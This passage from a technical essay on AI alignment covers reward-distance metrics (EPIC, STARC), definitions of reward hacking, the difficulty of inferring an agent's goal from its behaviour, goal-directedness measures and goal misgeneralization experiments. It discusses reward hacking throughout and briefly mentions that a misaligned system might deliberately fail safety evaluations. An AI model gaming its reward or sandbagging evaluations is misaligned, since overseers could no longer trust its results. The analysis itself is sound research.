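The guarantee is often weak. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, equal weights allow K to be as large as 400. If γ is 0.9, the bound then multiplies the distance by 64,000 and by ‖B‖₂, so the distance must be extremely small for the bound to rule anything out.

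Gleave and colleagues conclude that no distance between rewards can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment. For example, if an environment moves the agent to a random state whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well, so optimizing even the opposite of B causes no loss.

### STARC

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics, a later family of distances, get guarantees in both directions by fixing the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) had already adapted EPIC to the environment's actual dynamics, producing a distance called DARD. But Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, showed that rewards for impossible moves can still affect DARD. STARC metrics also ignore how a reward is divided among an action's possible next states, as long as its expected value stays the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two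 states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both cases has the same expected value as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. In a fixed environment, two rewards put all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by positive rescaling, potential shaping and this kind of redistribution.

To calculate a STARC distance, first replace each reward with a standard version that has no shaping or redistribution. One way is to choose any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and compute

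c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where V(s) is the expected total reward from following π from state s onward. The result is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Next, divide this standard version by its overall size to remove scale, unless it is zero everywhere. Finally, measure the distance between the two results. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses half the ordinary straight-line distance, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. With acting at random as the fixed policy, this again gives 0.998 for M in the three-action example.

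Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that γ is strictly between 0 and 1. For any STARC distance d, there is then a positive constant U such that, for every B and M and every pair of policies with J_M(π₂) ≥ J_M(π₁),

J_B(π₁) − J_B(π₂) ≤ U · (max J_B − min J_B) · d(B, M)

In words, if an optimizer moves from π₁ to π₂ without lowering its M-score, the resulting loss in B is at most a fixed multiple of the distance, as a share of B's full range. The optimizer doesn't have to be perfect, since the bound covers every such pair of policies. There is also a positive constant L such that, for every B and M, some pair with J_M(π₂) ≥ J_M(π₁) satisfies

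J_B(π₁) − J_B(π₂) ≥ L · (max J_B − min J_B) · d(B, M)

A large distance therefore guarantees that some such move causes a large loss, though a given optimizer may never make it. U and L depend on the environment and on which STARC distance we use, but not on the two goals. EPIC satisfies neither bound. One reason is that its guarantee scales with the size of B's rewards, which can be very large even when all policies score about the same on B.

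Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two distances with both guarantees stay within constant multiples of each other. They call this "essentially a complete answer" to the problem of measuring the distance between rewards. That seems too strong, because such distances can still differ on which of two goals is worse. For example, goal H scores x, y and z at 10, 0 and 8. The table gives two versions of the distance, one based on squared differences and one on absolute differences, both scaled to a maximum of 1. The last column shows the most B can lose when an agent changes policy without lowering its score on its own goal.

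| Goal | Distance (squares) | Distance (absolute) | Perfect optimizer's swap gap | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.998 | 1.000 | 10 | 10 |
| N | 0.665 | 0.688 | 4 | 10 |
| H | 0.680 | 0.667 | 0 | 9.2 |

N is closer to B than H is on the first measure, and H is closer on the second. A perfect optimizer pursuing H loses nothing on B, since both H and B rank x highest. But the first measure, the distance, also depends on outcomes that this optimizer never chooses. An agent that takes action 1 with probability 0.8 and action 2 otherwise scores 8 on H and 9.2 on B. If it switches to action 3, it still scores 8 on H but gets 0 on B. N's largest loss is 10 because N ranks B's best and worst outcomes equally. M, which exactly reverses B's ranking, has the same largest loss.

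On average, the distances predict losses fairly well. Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance, which rose to 0.873 with absolute differences. In a larger test with a simulated robot arm, distances estimated from samples put the test rewards in the expected order. However, the estimated distance between a reward and a randomly shaped copy of it was about 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate for the reward and its negative was 1.71.

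*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) argues that these methods need data that are often unavailable. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable moves between squares, but an agent that can only step to a neighboring square can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's first step averages over moves that may be missing from the data. The paper's alternative adds further averages to make up for the missing moves. In the paper's experiments, it was better at rating rewards as similar when they were inferred from the same agent and as dissimilar when they were inferred from different agents.

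They also find it somewhat contradictory for STARC to calculate the value of a policy when the purpose was to avoid the computation needed to learn one. The complaint about computation is fair, but calculating the value of a fixed policy doesn't require running an optimizer, because it involves no search for a better policy. The fixed policy also need not resemble anything the mesa-optimizer would do.

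### When can a goal never mislead?

We could require that raising the M-score never lower the B-score, instead of measuring a distance. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two rewards as *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. A tie under either reward doesn't count as an opposite order.

One example is a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 per room cleaned. If the robot's reward counts only the attic and bedroom, the pair of rewards is unhackable, because a plan that cleans fewer rooms never scores higher on the robot's reward than one that cleans more. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

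This robot has only eight plans to choose from, and the safe cases disappear when an agent has more freedom. For example, another goal might score x, y and z at 10, 10 and 0. If the agent must pick a single action, this goal treats x and y as equal but never reverses B's order. If the agent can choose at random, it could take action 1 with probability 0.7 and action 3 with probability 0.3. This policy scores 7 on both goals, which is better than action 2 under B, where action 2 scores 6, but worse under the other goal, where action 2 scores 10.

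The general theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy and all slight variations of it. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they order all the policies identically or one scores every policy the same. This still holds when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are considered. So if "M agrees with B" means that M never reverses B's order, M has to rank every policy exactly as B does. On this reading, the critic who called robust alignment an extreme case was right, though for a different reason.

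For a finite list of policies, the 2022 paper claimed that every reward has a non-trivial unhackable partner that isn't equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a missing condition. If we represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. Two points always do, and the claim fails for two policies because any second reward that distinguishes them either ranks them in the same order as the first, and so is equivalent to it, or reverses the order, which makes the pair of rewards hackable.

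*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves a parallel theorem about beliefs. With a rich enough set of policies, two world models must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same. A mistake in P's beliefs can therefore cause the same kind of reversal as a mistake in M. The problem is worse for beliefs on finite lists of policies, because the conditions that guarantee a safe partner for a reward don't guarantee one for a world model.

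These results concern whether any reversal exists, however small or unlikely. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot's reward may rank solving climate change below washing dishes, but the robot is very unlikely to come across a solution to climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest counting only reversals above some size. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for beliefs, ignoring any reversal unless both models put the difference between the policies above a threshold ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two models' predictions for any action differ by at most δ in total probability, no such reversal can occur as long as

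1/(1 − γ) ≤ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2

The left side is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 11 steps. Making the models ten times as accurate raises the limit only to about 33 steps.

Such thresholds can miss serious conflicts when applied to goals. In Cross and colleagues' railway example, humans prefer the best state to the train crash by 0.9, but the AI's goal favors the crash over that state by only 0.1. If both differences had to exceed 0.2, this reversal wouldn't count as a conflict.

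### Small average errors, large losses

People who learn rewards from data usually check the average error on examples like those in the data. This can be misleading. The railway goal is wrong only about the crash, but a perfect optimizer with this goal causes the crash. If the crash makes up one example in a thousand and the other states are equally common, the goal's average error is only 0.001, its correlation with human values is 0.988, and its EPIC distance from them is 0.08.

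To see where the loss comes from, let b be the best state according to B and m the best according to M. Then

B(b) − B(m) = [B(b) − M(b)] + [M(b) − M(m)] + [M(m) − B(m)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because M assigns its highest value to m. So the loss is at most the sum of M's errors about two states, b and m. Averages over a data set are a poor guide to these two errors if either state is rare in the data. If M greatly overrates some rare state, the optimizer is likely to find it, because it searches for the state with the highest value under M. The constant K in the EPIC bound measures how far the optimizer's choices can depart from the data in this way.

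*Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this problem in its definitions. It calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the states and actions that some base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the base policy. The railway goal qualifies if the base policy reaches the four states as often as they occur in the data, since that policy rarely causes a crash. Unlike the 2022 definition, this one compares only two policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method for correcting a proxy prevents hacking in this weaker sense. This guarantee is useful, but M can satisfy it and still be much worse than B.

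More data doesn't always help. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a three-state example in which a learned reward fits its training comparisons as well as any reward can but still leads to a bad policy. The comparisons reflect where a state leads as well as its immediate reward, so the learned reward treats a penalized step as good in itself because it leads to a high reward later. For one set of values allowed by the paper's theorem, the best policy averages 0.75 per step under the true reward, while the best policy for the learned reward averages −1. The error comes from what the comparisons measure, so it would remain even if they covered every state.

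### The same distance with different consequences

If the railway goal scores the crash at −1 instead of 1, the error is the same size and in the same state, and the EPIC distance is again about 0.07 to 0.08. But this goal only makes the AI too cautious about gambles that might end in a crash. A perfect optimizer that can choose any state loses nothing by pursuing it. A distance barely distinguishes the two errors, although one causes a disaster and the other is harmless.

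If we give errors more weight when they make a bad state look good, how much more depends on whether the system can reach that state and would search hard enough to find it, which are facts about the environment and P. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows how much these facts matter for language models trained by policy gradient, a method that gradually makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. An error about an output that the initial model almost never produces has a negligible effect on training. Wrongly giving low scores to outputs with mediocre true rewards can speed up improvement by the true standard, because those outputs can otherwise attract probability and hold up progress for an arbitrarily long time. A distance that leaves out the initial model counts all of these errors, including the ones that would improve the result.

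## Can behaviour show which part is the goal?

We have to know what M is before we can measure its distance from B or ask what a perfect optimizer would do with it. Nobody writes M down when training a network, so the obvious way to find it is to infer it from what the network does.

Suppose an agent in the three-action example always takes action 1, which leads to outcome x. B scores x at 10, higher than y or z, so it is tempting to conclude that the agent's goal is B. But each of the following agents would do the same. (−B is B with the sign of every score reversed.)

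| Goal | How the agent chooses | Why it takes action 1 | Perfect optimizer's swap gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Correct beliefs, picks the highest score | x scores 10 | 0 |
| M | Believes actions 1 and 3 have each other's effects, picks the highest score | It expects z, which scores 10 | 10 |
| −B | Correct beliefs, picks the lowest score | x scores −10 | 10 |

If action 1 becomes unavailable, all three agents choose action 2, so they still behave alike. As combined systems, they do equally well by the standard of B. But if we judge each goal alone by what a perfect optimizer would do with it, the first agent's goal is faultless and the other two agents' goals are as bad as possible.

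Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity is general. They were interested in AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but the mathematics applies to any agent. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner* that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases, so it plays the role of P. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

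"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) assumes that the observer knows exactly how the environment works and knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. Still, for every policy π and every reward function, some planner (a map from reward functions to policies) produces π from that reward function, because a planner can ignore its input and always return π. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any goal.

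Researchers already knew that an agent's behavior in one environment may fit many reward functions, even ignoring harmless rescaling. Watching an optimal agent in enough environments can resolve that ambiguity, but the ambiguity between planner and reward can remain even after we observe the agent in every environment. A helper also can't avoid the problem by finding a policy that does tolerably well whatever the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the helper follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

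### Why simplicity doesn't select the intended pair

A planner that ignores its reward looks like a cheat, and the usual way to exclude such explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Their argument starts from the simplest pair compatible with π, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward yields π, and the instruction to do so is short, so π is at most slightly more complex than that pair. But from π, a few more lines of code produce any of these pairs:

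- a planner that always follows π, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the previous reward.

All three are therefore close to the minimum complexity, but none of their rewards shows what the agent wants. Hubinger and colleagues use the second reward to describe a bottle cap, whose only goal is to behave as it does.

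Another, less contrived rival reverses both parts of the pair that a sensible person would choose, so that the new planner does with −R whatever the old one did with R. The two reversals cancel out and add almost nothing to the length of the program, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes a goal from its opposite. The third agent in the table above is one example, and Filan's maze program, with its bad goal and its bad maximizer, is another.

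These results depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language that abbreviates the intended pair to a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which the operations above are short, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also consider penalizing slow programs, but that doesn't remove the first pair, which runs as fast as π itself. The second pair is slower because it runs π once for every available action, but a planner that can read the reward's source code could detect that the reward is calculated using π and run π only once.

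To show that simplicity actually favors the wrong pairs, they also need to show that the intended pair is more complex. They argue that it is, but call this a conjecture. The intended pair has to specify which parts of the agent's behavior are mistakes and how large they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full description of human behavior would include this effect but wouldn't label it a bias. People also disagree about what is rational, and some participants in another study changed their minds after hearing an argument.

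One critic replied that the intended pair can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behavior. If a brain works by applying a planner to a reward, the shortest program for the policy π might work the same way, and the contrived pairs would then be slightly longer because they must contain that program. The critic added that, by similar reasoning, physicists could not separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions of the universe, since one could always propose a "law" that lists every event.

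This objection is probably stronger for mesa-optimizers than for people. A mesa-optimizer by definition has an explicit goal that guides its search, whereas a person may have no single reward that drives all their behavior. But the reversed pair is still almost as simple as the intended one, and which one is a few symbols shorter may depend on the language used to describe them. Such a small difference in length is a poor basis for deciding whether a system has the right goal or its opposite.

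### What would "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" recover?

The behavioural objective was supposed to be available without looking inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the goal that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, a definition they take from *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). In that paper, the *reward-result gap* is the difference between an agent's learned reward and the reward recovered from its policy. Its listed causes include stopping training too early and exploring too little. These are defects of the optimizer, yet they appear as a difference between two rewards. That makes sense if inverse reinforcement learning treats the agent's behaviour as optimal and so interprets every mistake as a preference.

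If such a method assumes a perfect planner, then for the agent that pursues M but confuses actions 1 and 3, it recovers a goal that, like B, ranks x highest. The behavioural objective then differs from the mesa-objective, although Hubinger's 2020 definitions require the two to match. Assuming a perfect planner also makes his notion of capability robustness trivial, because every agent does perfectly on a goal chosen to make its behaviour optimal. A robot that gets stuck behind a wall because its route planner is poor would count as competently pursuing the goal of being stuck.

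A common alternative is to assume that agents make mistakes at random and make worse mistakes less often. This accounts for occasional slips, but the confused agent takes action 1 every time, so each observation would increase the probability assigned to the wrong goal. If we assume nothing about the planner, every goal remains possible. If we assume that the agent confuses actions 1 and 3, we can correctly infer that it wants z, but then we have supplied the facts about P that we hoped to separate from M.

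So "perfect" has to include an assumption about how goals produce behavior, as well as unlimited data and computation. Armstrong and Mindermann already grant the observer complete knowledge of the policy, and that isn't enough to identify the goal. Some methods consider a limited set of possible planners. Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as failing to plan far ahead. This can work when the agent's real planner is in the set.

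### What other evidence adds

We successfully judge other people's goals, often from very little behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to do this, people must share *normative assumptions* (beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational) that they didn't learn from observation alone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants unattended food, so we can infer something from its actions about where it believes the food is. With AI systems, we are often unsure of both beliefs and goals, so attributing either is "very underdetermined". There may not even be a fact about which of several similar beliefs a system has.

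Changing the environment by adding a new option can separate some pairs of agents. Suppose we offer the agents a gamble that performs action 1 with probability 0.55 and action 3 otherwise. The agent with goal B and correct beliefs values the gamble at 5.5 and action 2 at 6, so it takes action 2. The confused agent with goal M also values the gamble at 5.5, but it values action 2 at only 5, so it gambles. This test assumes that the goal and the confusion stay the same when the options change. It also works only because M happens to score y at 5. If M scored y at 6, the two agents would put identical values on every action and every gamble, and no choice among them would tell the agents apart.

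The forum post *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives a similar example. One program plays tic-tac-toe by searching for the best move under the current rules, and another looks up its moves in a table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first program adapts, but the second keeps making its old moves and loses. The post suggests that a goal should let us predict what an agent will do in new circumstances. But the goal "make the moves in this table" also predicts the second program's behavior perfectly. The post excludes such goals as too strange, but says it has no theory of where to draw the line.

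In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how much an agent's behaviour in known environments can tell us about its behaviour in new ones, assuming that a model of the world guides what the agent does. They describe these bounds as a theoretical limit on prediction from behavioural data alone. Their assumption is plausible for many agents, but it restricts P, excluding the planner that follows π whatever the goal.

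**New information and training.** We could also show the agents what the actions really do. The agent with goal B keeps taking action 1, while the confused agent with goal M switches to action 3. This test distinguishes them even if M scores y at 6, but only if the demonstration changes the agent's beliefs and not its goal. That assumption is reasonable for an agent that learns from a demonstration as a person would. But fine-tuning a network adjusts its parameters, which determine both P and M, so a change in behavior afterwards could come from either. The agent that minimizes −B also keeps taking action 1, because it had no false beliefs to correct.

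Engineers can often tell by prompting or light fine-tuning whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill. If rewording the request makes it succeed, it probably already had the skill. Everitt and colleagues have turned this idea into a measure. They estimate an agent's capabilities in controlled tasks, calculate the best it could do with those capabilities on a larger task, and compare that with its actual performance. The method assumes that the agent tries equally hard in the controlled tasks. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out that a system with misaligned goals might fail a safety evaluation on purpose if failing served those goals. We would then attribute to P a failure that M caused.

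Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat it, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action.

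If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. The code seems to show her goal, but only if the variable labeled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. If it represented her chance of losing, we would have to reverse our conclusion.

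The same difficulty came up in the comments on a forum post by Armstrong, where Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that Armstrong would say no, unless we also had a function that takes a snapshot of the model and returns the corresponding beliefs, preferences and biases. Researchers can look for such a function in a neural network by changing its internal states and observing the effects, but not by watching its behaviour alone.

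Automated methods have to build in similar assumptions. *AutoToM* (2025) infers an agent's goals and beliefs by estimating how likely its actions would be under different combinations of the two. Its instructions include the assumptions that agents act on their beliefs and that an action that conflicts with a belief is very unlikely, except when the agent's goal is to hinder others. This is sensible for people in ordinary situations, but it rules out the minimizer of −B in advance, so the method can't provide evidence that no such agent exists.

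### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A more modest question is how strongly an agent's behaviour suggests that it pursues a given goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict it. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), scores how much better we can predict the agent's actions by assuming it has the goal than by guessing at random.

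To get predictions from a goal, they need a planner, and they don't want to assume a perfect one. For every average score an agent could achieve on the goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision with goal U, these policies work like the Boltzmann optimizer in the railway example, starting from equal probabilities. The probability of action a is proportional to

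e^(β·U(a))

where β represents the agent's competence. With n available actions, the score is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E[log π_β(a) − log(1/n)]

Here π is the agent's real policy, π_β is the predicted one, and the average is over the actions the agent really takes.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes towards the side with cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives this a probability of 0.8, for an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse's score for wanting cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. If the agent can't affect the goal, the score is zero.

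β can be negative, so a mouse that always avoided cheese would also score 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could fix this by making the score negative whenever the agent does worse than chance on the goal. With that change, we can score the agents in the three-action example.

| Combined system | Action | Score for B | Score for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimizer, goal B | 1 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
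| Optimizer that confuses actions 1 and 3, goal M | 1 | 1.10 | −1.10 |
| Perfect optimizer, goal M | 3 | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| Optimizer that considers only actions 1 and 2, goal M | 2 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Three of these agents have the goal M, but their scores for M are −1.10, 1.10 and 0, so the score is a property of the combined system. More exactly, it is a property of the system's behaviour in one environment, since the first two agents are different systems with the same scores. Without the sign correction, both scores in each of the first three rows would be 1.10.

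When nobody knows which goal to test, MacDermott and colleagues search over a class of goals and report the highest score. This doesn't identify the agent's real goal either. The last agent in the table always produces outcome y, so goal N from earlier, which values only y, predicts its behaviour perfectly and scores 1.10, even though N is not the agent's real goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the choice of class matters, because if the class includes goals about the agent's own actions, every agent that behaves predictably gets the maximum score.

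One of their experiments shows that the best-fitting goal can differ from the real one even when the agent is a perfect optimizer. An agent crosses a grid of 40 squares to reach a goal region, while wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. The researchers enlarged the goal region from one square to four and calculated the optimal policy for each size.

| Goal squares | Score for the true goal | Highest score found for any goal |
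|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true goal mostly falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The other score stays high. An agent with several goal squares heads for the nearest ones, so its behavior fits the narrower goal of reaching just those squares better than it fits the goal it was designed to pursue. (With one square, the search found a worse fit than the true goal. It used a neural network to represent goals, and such a search can miss the best one.)

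In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues kept the goal fixed and made the agent act randomly more often. Its MEG score for the true goal fell from 2.4 with 10% random actions to 0.20 with 50%. They recommend interpreting MEG as a measure of evidence, which should fall as actions become more random. The lower score does not mean that the goal changed or became more benign. They also note that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference leads them to different parts of the environment.

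Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that measures of this kind confuse wanting something with being able to get it. A mouse might be looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. It scores zero, but so does every other mouse in that maze, whatever it wants. They also ask how finely we should describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

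The example with two mice comes closest to the problem of separating M from P. Each mouse can smell the cheese and watch the other. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing, which would be skilful pursuit of the cheese, or has a poor sense of smell, which would be a defect in the optimizer. The movement is consistent with both explanations.

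Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because it only describes how well a formal model fits a system. This seems too strong if it means no description is better than another. Two models that fit the same behavior may predict different behavior in a new maze, and we can check which is right. But the conclusion does apply to pairs of models that agree in every maze, which are the pairs Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about.

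The 2026 evaluation of language model agents combines both kinds of evidence. Its researchers changed the agent's environment in controlled ways and trained probes, simple models used to read information from a network's internal states. The agent's goal-directed behavior held up when they transformed a task without making it harder, and when it had to achieve one thing to achieve another. It was weaker on harder tasks, and objects that resembled goals but had nothing to do with the task affected what the agent did. An agent that heads for such an object might have a goal that includes it, which would be a flaw in M, or might have the right goal and mistake the object for its target, which would be a flaw in P.

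## Can the goal be found and changed inside a trained network?

Even if we know everything a system would do, we may not be able to tell what its goal is, but researchers can also examine a trained network and change parts of it. To run the swapped-goal comparison this way, they need to find the part that encodes M and make it encode B without changing anything else. The original network is then (P, M), and the edited one is (P, B).

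The goal would be easy to find and change in an agent that plans with two learned components, a transition model that predicts what each action will do and a reward model that scores the predictions. An engineer could change the goal by replacing the reward model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses such an agent and notes that improving its transition model can lead to worse outcomes if its reward model is biased. A network that learns to output actions directly has no component labeled "reward model", and any parameters that do encode a goal may also have other functions.

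### How much can change before it is a different optimizer?

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* recounts a 2023 argument by von Oswald and colleagues that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, perform linear regression on examples in their input. This would make them mesa-optimizers for the regression error, though not agents. In a forum discussion about a transformer that does such regression by gradient descent, one participant accepted that an optimizer should be a search process that can be pointed at different goals, but wasn't sure what would qualify. Would a circuit qualify if the prompt could select which of three kinds of error it minimized? Would it qualify if no prompt could do this, but an engineer could by changing one parameter? How much of the circuit could the engineer change before it was a new circuit rather than the old one with a new goal?

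A small example shows why this is hard to answer. Say the circuit has to find the number c that best fits the data 0, 0 and 9. If the goal is to minimize the sum of squared errors, the best c is the average, 3. For the sum of absolute errors it is the median, 0, and for the largest error it is the midpoint between the smallest and largest values, 4.5.

For squared errors, each step of gradient descent adds up the errors and moves c in proportion to the total. For absolute errors, each step only counts how many data points lie above and below c. An engineer could switch between these goals by changing what the circuit does to each error before adding them up. But to minimize the largest error, the circuit has to compare the errors with one another, and it may not have the connections to do that. Adding those connections would change the optimizer as well as the goal.

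Even the easier switch causes trouble. The steps shrink as c approaches the best value with squared errors but not with absolute errors, so after the switch c keeps overshooting 0. The engineer could fix this by reducing the step size over time, but the step size is part of P. We can either leave P alone, which may handicap the new goal, or adjust P to suit the new goal, which means changing more than the goal.

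The participant suspected that there might be no clear cutoff, as with most definitions in the field. That seems right, but some edits are better evidence than others. If we replaced every parameter with those of a network trained on B, we would install a new goal but learn nothing about the old optimizer. An edit is more convincing if it is small, if similar edits can install many different goals, and if the network stays as skillful as it was. The edit also has to leave the network's beliefs unchanged, which is harder to check.

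### Skill without the right goal

Before anyone tried such edits, researchers had observed goal misgeneralization in the behavior of trained agents. This is when an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. In the best-known demonstration, Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Then they put the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

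Agents missed the coin much less often when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the training levels. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level responded to it somewhat, since they missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

Part of a trained network can look very much like the agent's goal even though the agent doesn't use it to choose actions. The training method gives the network two outputs: an actor, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images and found them much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. So the critic had learned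 to assign high value to reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Replacing the critic after training wouldn't change what the agent does, because the actor doesn't use the critic's estimates when choosing actions.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test to distinguish a wrong goal from a loss of skill. For a path τ that the agent takes through its environment, they compare two probabilities:

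p_agent(τ) = Σ_R η(R) · p(τ | R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d η(d) · p(τ | d)

The first formula gives the probability that an agent pursuing some reward function R would take this path, averaged over possible reward functions with weights η(R). The second gives the probability, averaged in the same way, that the path would be taken by a *device*, which is a fixed rule d that gives a response to each observation and has no goal. If the agent earns little reward in a new environment, but its paths are on average more probable under the first formula than the second, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

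They tried the test on scripted paths in a grid of 400 squares. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading efficiently to the goal's former location came from an agent, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation models agents as heading straight for their goals apart from random slips, so a systematic error can look like a goal, as it can in inverse reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues point out practical limits, including the difficulty of choosing the weights and the computation needed in large environments. They also state that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization.

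### Capability as quick tuning

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization for any learning system, not just reinforcement learning. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if developers can tune it to do the task well there, by prompting or light fine-tuning, more quickly than they could teach it from scratch. A goal is *consistent* with the model's behavior if the model does the corresponding task well with no tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of what the intended goal requires, but its behavior is consistent with some other goal and not the intended one.

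One of their agents learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot, even though it could observe its own negative rewards. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of capability.

This definition is close to a swapped-goal comparison. The untuned model's score is the score of (P, M), and the quickly tuned model stands in for (P, B). But tuning can change P as well as M, and the definition sets no limit on how much tuning counts as quick. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional. They also don't require the model to represent a goal internally, so a model can meet the definition even if it has no internal goal to swap.

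On this account, goals can also be a matter of degree. In another of their experiments, an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but less single-mindedly than an agent that always preferred shields would. Training on episodes of 100 steps fixed the problem.

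Later work has also looked for remedies. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with an algorithm for "concept extrapolation" pursued the coin correctly after it moved. The agent kept learning in the new levels but received no reward information there. This result is encouraging, but the agent used a different algorithm from the start, so it doesn't show that a quick adjustment would have made the original agents pursue the coin. Other researchers looked for the goal inside the networks.

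### Moving the cheese inside a maze-solving network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

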